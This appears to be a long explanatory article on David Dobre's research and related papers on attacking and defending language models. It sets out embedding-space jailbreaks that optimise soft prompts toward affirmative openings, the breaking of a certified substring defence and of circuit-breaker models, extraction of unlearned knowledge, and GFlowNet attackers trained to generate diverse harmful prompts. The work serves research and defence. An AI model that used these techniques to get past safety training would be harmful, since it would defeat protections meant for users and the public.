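# David Dobre's research on adversarial attacks and defences for language models

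## Who David Dobre is, and why he and his co-authors distrust most tests of defences

David Dobre is a PhD student at the Université de Montréal and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He studies how the safety training of language models fails under deliberate attack, and how better training might prevent those failures. His supervisor is Gauthier Gidel, a professor at the university and a member of Mila's core faculty. Mila's *David Dobre* page lists his topics as AI safety, deep learning, generative models, natural language processing and representation learning, but nearly everything he has published since 2023 concerns attacks and defences.

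He started in optimisation, the mathematics used to train neural networks. Gidel's site lists a 2022 paper with Dobre as third of six authors. It studies methods that clip the very large errors random noise can occasionally produce in a class of problems that includes two-player games. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the three large machine-learning conferences, along with ICML and ICLR. A second optimisation paper, on problems with constraints, followed at ICML in 2024. This background is relevant to his work on safety because most of the attacks he studies are also optimisation problems.

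Dobre's safety work began in 2023, and much of it was done with Leo Schwinn, who co-authored five of his seven papers on attacks and defences. Gidel co-authored all seven. Schwinn is a lecturer at the Technical University of Munich and once did an internship at Mila, according to his page, *Leo Schwinn*. The author orders up to 2025 come from the *Dobre, David* page of ML Anthology, an index of conference and workshop papers. Dobre is first author only on the latest paper, *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026), which lists his first affiliation as ServiceNow AI Research, the research arm of a business-software company.

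| Year | Paper | Venue | Dobre's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* | NeurIPS workshop | 2nd of 4 |
| 2024 | *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* | ICML workshop | 2nd of 6 |
| 2024 | *Soft Prompt Threats* | NeurIPS | 2nd of 5 |
| 2024 | *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* | NeurIPS | 2nd of 6 |
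| 2025 | *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* | ICLR | 4th of 11 |
| 2025 | *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* | ICLR workshop | 2nd of 5 |
| 2026 | *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* | Preprint | 1st of 6 |

Dobre does not seem to have a personal website. His public views are in his papers, all of which he wrote with others, so none of the claims are his alone.

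### Tokens, attacks and threat models

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and does all later computation on those vectors. The difference between tokens and embeddings matters a great deal to an attacker. Someone who can only type has to switch from one token to another, with nothing in between, while someone who can set the embeddings can use calculus to find the direction that helps most and move them by tiny amounts.

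Safety tuning is training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. An adversarial attack is an input that someone has found, by optimisation or search, to make the model do what that training was meant to prevent. The difficulty of an attack depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, can see and can change.

Attackers have roughly three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can compute anything from them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every attacker has white-box access to it. A black-box attacker can only send ordinary queries and read the replies. A grey-box attacker can't see the weights either, but has some extra feature, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's answer.

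### The lesson from image classifiers

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) opened this line of work and is mostly an argument about testing. It starts with the history of image classifiers. In 2014 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers then proposed many defences, but later tests broke most of them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

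That last detail is central to the argument, because the original authors could have run the attacks that broke their defences, and either did not run them or ran them badly. The failures therefore can't be put down to ordinary progress in designing attacks. Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow adoption of good testing practice. They say it forces other researchers to spend time correcting published results, and leaves people who deploy a broken defence believing they are safe.

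When the paper appeared in October 2023, the same thing seemed likely to happen with language models. Earlier that year, one group had reported that existing text attacks worked poorly against safety-tuned models, and had guessed that better attacks would succeed. Another group soon built a better one and found that attacks computed on fairly small models also worked on the largest commercial ones. The first defences followed almost immediately. Schwinn and colleagues presented their warning at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a NeurIPS workshop on failure modes.

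Their remedy starts with stating the threat model. Two groups can report very different numbers for the same defence because one let the attacker change more tokens, and if neither group recorded this, readers can't tell why the numbers differ. The paper lists six things that a test of a language model should specify, each ranging from a tightly limited attacker to an unrestricted one.

| Dimension | Most limited attacker | Least limited attacker |
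|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Faces instructions tuned to stop the attack | Faces none |
| Input prompt | Adds text to a request fixed in advance | Controls the whole input |
| Modality | Text only | Images or audio as well |
| Target | One exact response | Any unwanted behaviour |
| Token budget | A set number of tokens | No limit |
| Attack stage | Ordinary text | The embeddings themselves |

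A model that accepts images takes continuous numbers as input, so it inherits computer vision's unsolved problem of adversarial attacks. Attack stage matters because only someone with the weights can set a model's embeddings, which exposes open-weight models to attacks that closed models don't face. The paper also sketched an embedding-space attack, which Schwinn, Dobre and others developed in detail a year later.

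Schwinn and colleagues want to limit the attacker as little as is reasonable. They argue that a narrow threat model invites defences that work only within it, and they say looser limits give the most accurate lower bound on robustness. They are right in one sense, since a defence that withstands an attacker with few limits also withstands a more restricted one. But a test always runs a particular attack, and even with loose limits, a better attack under the same rules may still get through.

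Dobre and his co-authors recommend that everybody test defences on the same small, simple datasets of harmful requests, so that results are comparable and there are fewer places to make a mistake. In 2023 the field had no agreed benchmark, and people may never agree on a definition of "harmful", since they differ by culture, upbringing and age. The authors concede that researchers will be able to tune their defences to a small dataset. To measure this, they suggest a method that vision researchers already use, which is to write a second dataset later and see how far the scores drop. They based their advice partly on the state of the field at the time, when attacks on text were still inefficient and wrong evaluations therefore likely. They also recommend leaving the attacker unrestricted, and I think this is consistent with using simple test questions, because the two choices guard against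 different errors.

### One broken guarantee

To show that the danger was real, Dobre and his co-authors looked for a defence against the best-known text attack of 2023. They found one, released a month after the attack, that came with a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee. The defence cut each incoming message into all its possible substrings, had a second model check every one, and refused the message if any substring looked harmful. The original harmful request would still be among the substrings whatever gibberish an attacker appended, so the defence would catch it at least as often as the checker caught harmful requests with nothing appended.

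The reasoning is sound if an attack always contains a request that the checker can recognise as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues relaxed that assumption and, in less than a day, obtained a harmful answer without the checker flagging anything. They think the original evaluation should have varied the request as well as the text around it, since a real attacker can choose both.

They write that this breaks the certified claim. It would be more exact to say that the theorem still holds but covers less than a reader would suppose. The evidence is also thin, as they acknowledge. They call the experiment an example, not a complete evaluation, and the code for the defence was not yet public. One case against one defence cannot show that most defences for language models fail, and in 2023 that broader claim rested on the analogy with image classifiers. Much stronger support came in 2025, when Nasr,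 Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

### What a proof can cover

Certificates have a better record in vision, where Dobre worked on them with Thomas Altstidl, Schwinn and others. Classifiers are usually tested empirically, by attacking them and counting how many pictures they still label correctly. That count can only fall as attacks improve. A certified defence instead proves, for a given picture x, that the label stays the same for every change δ of size at most ε, so no future attack within that limit can succeed.

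One way to get such a proof is to build the network so that its output never moves farther than its input does. Schwinn describes one of his 2024 papers with colleagues as a study of these networks, which are called Lipschitz-1. If the correct label's score leads the runner-up's by m, the output has to move at least m/√2 to close the gap, so the input has to move at least that far too. Any smaller change to the input provably doesn't change the label. A lead of 0.2 is enough to protect against changes of up to ε = 36/255, or about 0.14.

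These methods certify too few pictures to be of much practical use. Other researchers had found that extra training images from a generative model help ordinary adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tried the same for certified training. According to the abstracts that Mila reproduces, this raised the best certified results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, by 3.95 percentage points for changes of total length up to 36/255, and by 1.39 points for changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Results improved similarly on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. An earlier version from 2023 adds that the gap between a network's accuracy on its training pictures and on new ones is a useful guide to how much the generated data will help.

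These gains are solid, but the problem is narrow. The guarantee covers only very small changes to small images, and it depends on a sensible way to measure the size of a change. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues point out in *AdversariaLLM* (2025) that language models have no natural equivalent of this measure, because a realistic attacker may write almost anything. A certificate for text therefore has to hold something else fixed. The substring defence held the request fixed, and it failed when the request changed.

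### Whether testing has improved since 2023

The stated norm is now adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs the attack around the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of one family of defences, calls it a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and Dobre and colleagues describe it as the usual way to evaluate a proposed defence. Practice is less consistent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards), compares 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and finds that 20 of them evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

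Since 2023, several of Dobre's regular co-authors have studied testing methods in papers he did not co-author. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), including Schwinn and Gidel, examine the whole process, from choosing questions to scoring answers. They conclude that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring add so much noise that a fair comparison is sometimes impossible.

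Some of that noise comes from software bugs. The toolbox in *AdversariaLLM* reimplements 12 attacks with the bugs fixed. One bug let attacks settle on token sequences that no typed text could produce, and a stricter filter caught some of these in 94% of 3,000 runs. Fixing this bug and others in token handling raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, questions and attack algorithm. Earlier tests with the faulty code had made those models look safer than they were. There has been only moderate progress towards the shared standards hoped for in the 2023 paper. *AdversariaLLM* acknowledges that few researchers took up earlier frameworks, and that new papers often still come with their own code.

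Attacks on language models are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers. A test of an image classifier only has to check whether the label changed, but someone has to read a language model's reply and decide whether it is harmful. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, called the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from Munich and Mila with Schwinn as corresponding author, checked four judges against 6,642 human labels, on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did barely better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the authors corrected for replies the judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

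The coin-flip figure covers only replies that a first automated judge had already flagged, because the human labellers saw no others. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and accuracy over everything a model writes would be higher. The finding still undermines reported success rates, because those rates are made up of flagged replies. By the paper's counts, the labellers found 5,205 of the 6,642 replies harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped.

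The two sets of errors are worse together than alone. Faulty attack code makes models look too safe, while judges that wrongly count attacks as successful make them look too weak, so nobody can correct the older results by simply raising or lowering every number. One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to keep only the 41 test behaviours that judges handle most consistently, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This is close to the 2023 advice about simple benchmarks.

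In their 2026 paper, Dobre and his colleagues mostly avoid the difficulty by trying to make a model give one specific, easily recognised answer, such as a recommendation to buy a particular stock. They check for keywords to determine whether the attack worked, and count it as a failure if the answer appears too early. They use a judge model only to grade the quality of the ordinary replies along the way. In the 2023 paper's terms, this is close to the narrowest kind of target, but it means the success rate does not depend on anyone's definition of harm.

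## Attacks with full access to a model: safety tuning and unlearning

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues outlined the embedding-space attack and tested it on Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had released that year. For every harmful request in the test set, the attack made the model begin its reply by agreeing to help, after an average of 8.8 passes through the network. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied the attack more fully, asking whether it gets past safety tuning in general and whether it can recover knowledge that a developer has tried to delete.

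### How the attack works

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Once a reply has opened with "Sure, here is", the model usually goes on to comply with the request. An attacker can therefore optimise for a few agreeable opening words rather than a whole harmful answer.

The attacker leaves the weights alone, turns the request into embeddings as usual, and adds some extra vectors after them, known as a soft prompt. Only these vectors change during the attack. Write e for the embeddings of the request, a for the extra vectors, F for the model and y for the wanted opening. The attack then looks for the a that minimises

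L(F(e ‖ a), y)

where ‖ means putting one sequence after the other, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the opening a higher probability. Each step updates the vectors by

a ← a − α · sign(∇L(F(e ‖ a), y))

For every number in a, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's size, so every number moves by the same small amount α. In 2023 the authors found that the attack also worked without the sign function, but took about ten times as many steps.

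Searching over words is far slower than attacking the embeddings directly. A model like Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens to choose from, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another, because their embeddings may be far apart. The attacker has to try many swaps, run the model on each, and keep the best. An embedding attack can change every number in its vectors at once after one forward and one backward pass, with no limit on how far they move. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while the four text attacks in the comparison took about 210 to 2,200 seconds.

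The drawback of this faster attack is that its vectors match no real tokens, so nobody can type them. Rounding each vector to its nearest token stops the attack from working. Schwinn and colleagues partly got round this by asking a model under attack to write jailbreaks in ordinary text. With 200 attempts for each request, this succeeded 43.6% of the time on requests not used in the optimisation. Without the attack, the model generally declined to write jailbreaks.

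An individual attack fits new vectors to each request. A universal attack fits one set of vectors to N requests by minimising the average loss (1/N) Σ L(F(eᵢ ‖ a), yᵢ), with the attacker hoping they will also work on new requests. The universal attack is closer to removing a model's safety tuning, because the attacker does the work once and can then ask anything.

### Results against safety tuning

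The safety results are now mostly of historical interest, because the main models date from 2023 and 2024 and most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Individual attacks took about nine steps on average to make a model begin its reply affirmatively. They succeeded on every request for every model tested, including the much larger Llama 3 70B.

The comparison with fine-tuning (training the model further until it stops refusing) changed between the February 2024 preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* and the NeurIPS version. Both versions report tests of Llama 2 on held-out requests.

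| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests used to fit the attack | 25% | 50% |
| How a reply counted as harmful | No refusal phrase in it | A judge model's verdict |
| Fine-tuning, 50 steps | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Universal embedding attack | 93.6% after 90 steps | 91.6% after 20 steps |
| Steps the attack needed to match fine-tuning | 30 | 9 |

The fine-tuning figure oddly stayed at exactly 88.8% when both the requests and the scoring had changed, and the authors don't explain why. The fine-tuning was also brief, with only 100 training examples. The evidence that embedding attacks take little compute is strong, but a lead of three to five points over such a brief run doesn't establish that they are more effective.

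The main weakness is how success was measured. The preprint's keyword test counts nonsense as a success if it contains no apology. The judge model is an improvement, though judges have the problems described in the previous section, and neither version checked whether the answers were correct. The authors acknowledge that they did not test whether forcing a model to agree makes it invent more. In one of their examples, the model answers a request about killing a neighbour with a guide to fraud.

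The 100% figure also depends on a lenient way of counting. The researchers read the model's output at 20 points during the optimisation and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 replies was harmful. In the preprint, the strongest individual attack on Llama 2 scored 68.5% at the first affirmative opening and 100% across all the readings. The difference matters in comparisons with other attacks, though not to an attacker who can skim 20 replies. According to the appendix, the researchers also generated each reply after the request, the attack vectors and the target opening, so the model apparently began with its agreement already written. Anyone with the weights can insert such an opening, and a run with the opening but without the vectors would have shown how much the vectors added.

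Circuit breaking is a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Its developers had reported that nearly every attack against it failed, including attacks on the model's internal activations. But universal embedding attacks succeeded on 97.5% and 96.25% of held-out requests against two circuit-breaker models. For these models, Schwinn and colleagues gave the attack more steps and a different starting point, the kind of adaptive testing they had asked for in 2023.

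### Recovering deleted knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous biology. The obvious way to test it is to ask the model about the removed subject. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that a model could be unable to answer and still hold the knowledge, so they used their attack as an "interrogation" tool.

They first attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help, each with a short answer that a keyword search could find, and checked them by hand. The response openings they optimised for did not contain the answers. When asked to name Harry's godfather, the unlearned model talked about a character in a different novel, but under attack it named Sirius Black.

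| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% (19 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% (2 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% (17 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% (about 15 of 55) |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2% (21 of 55) |

The last three rows use the cumulative success rate, a measure the authors introduced. For n questions, let Rᵢ be the set of all the model's responses to question i and aᵢ the correct answer. The rate is (1/n) Σ δᵢ, where δᵢ is 1 if aᵢ appears anywhere in Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. A single correct response among a hundred wrong ones therefore gives the question a full score. The authors justify this on security grounds, arguing that a model should not reveal sensitive information however often somebody asks.

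That standard is sensible for a secret, but it makes the rows hard to compare. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each try, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The combined attack's 38.2% therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model knows more than the original, which had one try at each question rather than 100.

Real tries are not independent. According to the preprint, an average round of random sampling got 3.6% of the questions right. If that chance had been the same for every question, 100 rounds would have recovered about 97% of the answers. They recovered 27.8%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of questions, while about 40 others were never answered correctly. The success rate per try is a fairer comparison of the two methods, and the preprint reports 9.7% for attacks that triggered the affirmative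 opening, against 3.6% for random sampling. The attack does seem to do more than provide extra guesses.

The best embedding result, 30.9%, took more guesses than a reader would assume from the table, because the authors read out an answer from every layer of the network at each step of the attack. When they used only the last layer, whose output is what a user would see, the best score was 25.5%.

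The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues taught Llama 2 the answers, then used two standard methods to make it unlearn 1% of them. They scored its responses with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with a reference answer. Ordinary prompting scored 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods, and the attacks raised these scores to between 0.49 and 0.54. These scores are also cumulative, which the paper defines as the minimum over a set of responses, though it presumably means the maximum.

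The NeurIPS version adds a small experiment on text that nobody had tried to make the model forget. The authors fitted one universal attack to 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book. When Llama 3 8B was given 100 other sentences to continue, the attack raised the overlap between its output and the real continuations from 0.11 to 0.22. The authors regard this as extraction of training data, but 0.22 is a low overlap, and some of the gain could come from imitating the book's style.

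### Whether the attack reveals knowledge or supplies it

A strong enough optimised input might put the answer into the model instead of drawing it out. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this by counting how many extra input vectors it took to make a model produce a given TOFU answer. For Llama 2, the average was 2.95 for a model that had learned the facts, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had then unlearned them, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen them. None of the differences was statistically significant. They also made a model output 150 random characters with a single vector, and over 400 with ten. No model had memorised those strings, so they must have come from the vectors.

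This settles the question for Chen and colleagues' audit, in which the attacker optimises towards the known answer. They present it as the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*, but in that paper Schwinn and colleagues optimised only towards an opening such as "Sure, the answer is". A vector fitted to that phrase has no obvious way to contain the name of Harry Potter's godfather.

Other results from the Harry Potter test also suggest that the knowledge was in the model. Individual attacks with 20 vectors did worse than those with one (20% against 25.5%), whereas more vectors should have helped if they had been supplying the answers. Universal attacks did better than individual ones, and one fitted to a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest.

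The TOFU result is more doubtful. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model released before TOFU existed and trained it on questions about some of the invented authors. It then did better on questions about the others, even though it could not have known about them. The benchmark evidently has patterns that a model can learn without any facts, and a universal attack might also pick them up. Word overlap is also a loose measure, since an answer in the right form shares words with the reference even when it gives the wrong name.

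Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about attacks that use ordinary text. An earlier study had used a 100-token prefix to bring an unlearned model to nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology. Recording the answers to 55% of the questions takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prefix was therefore long enough to contain the answers, but the attackers had fitted it to fewer than ten questions, which gave them little chance to encode the others.

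Their experiment is harder to dismiss. They overtrained a small model on the test questions, used seven of those questions to fit a prefix to the overtrained model, and then gave the prefix to the original model, which had unlearned nothing. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge. The prefix might instead have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions, but either way, a prefix can raise a score by about 14 points even when there is no deleted knowledge to recover.

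The most useful control would be to run the identical attack on a model that was never trained on the material. This is impractical for Harry Potter, because every large model has been trained on text about him. It is easy for TOFU, though *Soft Prompt Threats* doesn't report it. The original model should also get as many tries as the unlearned one. A third check would be whether the attack can produce false answers as readily as true ones. More generally, Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors put as little information into the model as they can.

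An auditor could also examine the model's internal representations directly. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a measure of the knowledge left in them, and reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 between this measure and the success of two kinds of attack. These results are encouraging, but because the measure is validated against attacks, some of the doubt about what the attacks show also applies to the measure.

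### Whether anyone can protect an open-weight model

In 2023, Dobre and his co-authors asked whether it was possible to safeguard open-weight models against embedding attacks. By 2024 they had become more pessimistic. They pointed out that image classifiers had remained vulnerable to attacks on continuous inputs for about a decade, and wrote that "technical solutions seem insufficient" at this stage. They hoped instead that awareness of the risk would keep people from deploying these models irresponsibly in critical settings, and did not call on developers to withhold weights.

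One objection is that this adds little, because anyone with the weights can already fine-tune the refusals away. Later evidence mostly supports the premise. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering, including the embedding attack, against 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to each model. At least one attack worked on each model without much damage to its general ability. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning on data built around jailbreaks. Fine-tuning therefore looks stronger, when properly tuned, than it did in the 2024 comparison.

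Testers still need attacks other than fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound on what any attack can extract, which is reasonable in principle because fine-tuning can change every weight, but developers have since built defences specifically against it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models with such defences using well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning, and raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A developer who had tested these models only against fine-tuning would have thought them safe. The embedding attack is valuable because it too can reveal weaknesses that fine-tuning misses, and it takes so little compute that it later became practical to use inside training.

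Better training could make safeguards last, but methods applied after a model has acquired its knowledge have performed poorly so far. The 21 models in *TamperBench* included five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, and attacks succeeded against all five. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers break them in several hundred.

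Removing the knowledge from the data before training has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. They also held up fairly well against optimised changes to their internal activations, an attack closely related to the embedding attack. Those changes raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for multiple choice rather than the missing knowledge,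 a confusion that also affects unlearning audits.

This is good evidence that the pessimism of 2024 was too broad. An attacker can't recover knowledge a model never learned, so they would have to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the relevant passage when it was put in the prompt. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They argue that expert data may become the real bottleneck for attackers, and note that the set of biology documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

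Filtering also seems to work only for specialised knowledge. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot remove a general tendency, such as willingness to go along with a harmful request. The dangers that Schwinn and colleagues listed in 2024 were mostly phishing, impersonation and influencing elections, which require fluent, persuasive writing rather than specialised knowledge. A developer can hardly filter such writing out of a language model's training data.

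## Attacks through ordinary text and images: generated prompts, examples and cached memory

The embedding-space attack requires a model's weights, and its vectors can't be entered as text. Most attackers can only send text or images. To find a model's weak points before these attackers do, developers search for inputs that elicit harmful responses, which is called red-teaming, and then train the model to refuse them. Writing the prompts by hand is slow. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), Dobre and his co-authors trained one language model to write them for another.

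### Why a reward-maximising attacker repeats itself

The attacker in this work is a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful, which becomes the attacker's reward. The method needs only black-box access to the target.

Earlier researchers had used ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker to maximise its average reward. Suppose only three prompts work, with rewards of 8, 8 and 4. An attacker that always writes the first prompt averages 8, and no mixture can beat that, so the attacker gains no reward by keeping the other two. A developer who trained the model to refuse only the first prompt would leave it vulnerable to the others.

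A GFlowNet is a generative model that learns to sample each object with probability proportional to its reward, p(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the rewards. In the example Z is 20, so the GFlowNet samples the three prompts with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It finds all three, and the average reward drops only slightly, from 8 to 7.2.

Lee and colleagues multiply two factors to get the reward for a prompt x:

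R(x) = h(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here h(x) is the geometric mean of the classifier's harmfulness scores over several replies. The term p_ref(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt, which measures how natural the prompt looks. Without p_ref(x), the attacker starts to generate gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. The constants β and γ set how sharply the reward favours harmfulness and naturalness.

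The attacker then learns by minimising the trajectory balance loss,

L(x) = (log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])²

where p(x) is the product of the probabilities the attacker gave to each token of the prompt. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so Z is a number that the attacker learns along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt exactly when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

This loss alone does not prevent collapse. If the attacker in the example always wrote the first prompt and had learned Z = 8, the loss on that prompt would be (log [8 · 1/8])² = 0, and training on its own samples would never correct the mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore also train the attacker on stored prompts from earlier in the run and on samples drawn with extra randomness.

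Balancing the reward's two factors, harmfulness and likelihood under the reference model, was harder. In one of the paper's examples, two grammatical prompts scored about as well for harmfulness as a third, shorter one, but were far less likely. At the settings in the paper's appendix, the shorter prompt's reward is therefore more than 10²⁴ times larger, so an attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would almost never generate the other two.

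To avoid this problem in the second stage, Lee and colleagues keep every first-stage prompt that passes a threshold on both factors and discard the trained attacker. They then retrain the original model to imitate the saved prompts, giving each equal weight. This stage takes about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. To train an attacker for a different target, they can rescore the saved prompts on that target and repeat only the second stage.

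### What the prompts can break, and what they can fix

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, and tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on that model and ten others. The table gives the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply from each of four of these models. REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
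|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet stage alone | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| Full method | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

REINFORCE scored zero on nine of the ten other models and worked only on the tenth. Its prompts were almost identical, so this was effectively a test of one prompt, and the 98% score is little indication of how many weaknesses it had found. The novelty bonus was meant to prevent this kind of collapse, but the attacker found no working prompts with it. Much of the full method's success evidently comes from the second stage, although that stage depends on the first to supply the prompts. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model that was not used in any of the training.

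To test defences, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2b-it on each method's prompts, paired with refusals, and attacked every copy with every method. New prompts from the full method succeeded 3.75% of the time against the copy tuned on that method's earlier prompts. They succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against the other copies, about as often as against the untuned model. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

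The 3.75% figure is flattering because that copy was tested on new samples from the same attacker that supplied its training data. Tests against other attack methods are fairer. Tuning on the full method's prompts also cut the success rate of prompts that a model wrote by imitating a few examples, from 18% to 1.7%. The two reinforcement-learning attackers scored zero against all the tuned copies, so their results can't be used to compare the defences.

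A more serious limit is that the same classifier both rewards and grades the prompts. When Lee and colleagues used a weaker hate-speech classifier as the reward, the attacker learned to write nasty-sounding prompts that Llama 2 plainly refused, yet the classifier scored several of these exchanges at 0.9 or above. They switched to Llama-Guard, a stronger safety classifier from Meta, which scored the same refusals near zero. But training would still reward the attacker for exploiting any of Llama-Guard's mistakes, and the evaluation would count them as successes. Automated judges did badly against human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the success rates are best read as comparisons between methods under one judge.

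### Later versions of the method

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that the full method still concentrated on a few kinds of harm. Its prompts could look diverse by the usual measure, the distance between sentence embeddings, even when most of them asked for someone's private information in different words. They therefore stop the attacker periodically, train the target to refuse every prompt found so far, and restart the attacker from scratch. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to search for different ones.

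This added about 6% to the training time. The new attacker's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model tuned on the original method's prompts, while the original method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model tuned on the new attacker's. The classifier problem remains, however. One of the new prompts shown in the paper only asks whether it is wrong to want to hurt people, and the classifier labelled it as violent crime.

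Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, instead blame the learned Z, which is hard to estimate and can make training unstable, and the noise in the classifier's scores. They compare prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

Z cancels out, so in the earlier example the attacker only has to learn that the first prompt should be twice as likely as the third. The method also ignores pairs of prompts whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and replaces the naturalness factor with a simple cut-off based on a prompt's least likely tokens.

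Out of 1,024 prompts, their attacker produced 134 distinct successful attacks, compared with about 17 for the GFlowNet baseline, at similar success rates (92.6% and 93.8%). It also succeeded 22.5% of the time against a model tuned on the baseline's prompts, while the baseline succeeded 0.03% of the time against a model tuned on their attacker's prompts. The baseline may be weaker than the full 2024 method, because their description covers its loss and its store of old prompts but doesn't mention the retraining stage.

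The paper presents the removal of Z as its main idea, but in its ablation the new cut-off produced more of the increase in distinct attacks. With the old loss, changing only the naturalness factor raised the number from 14 to 67. Removing Z then raised it to 108. This is consistent with the trouble that Lee and colleagues had with the same factor.

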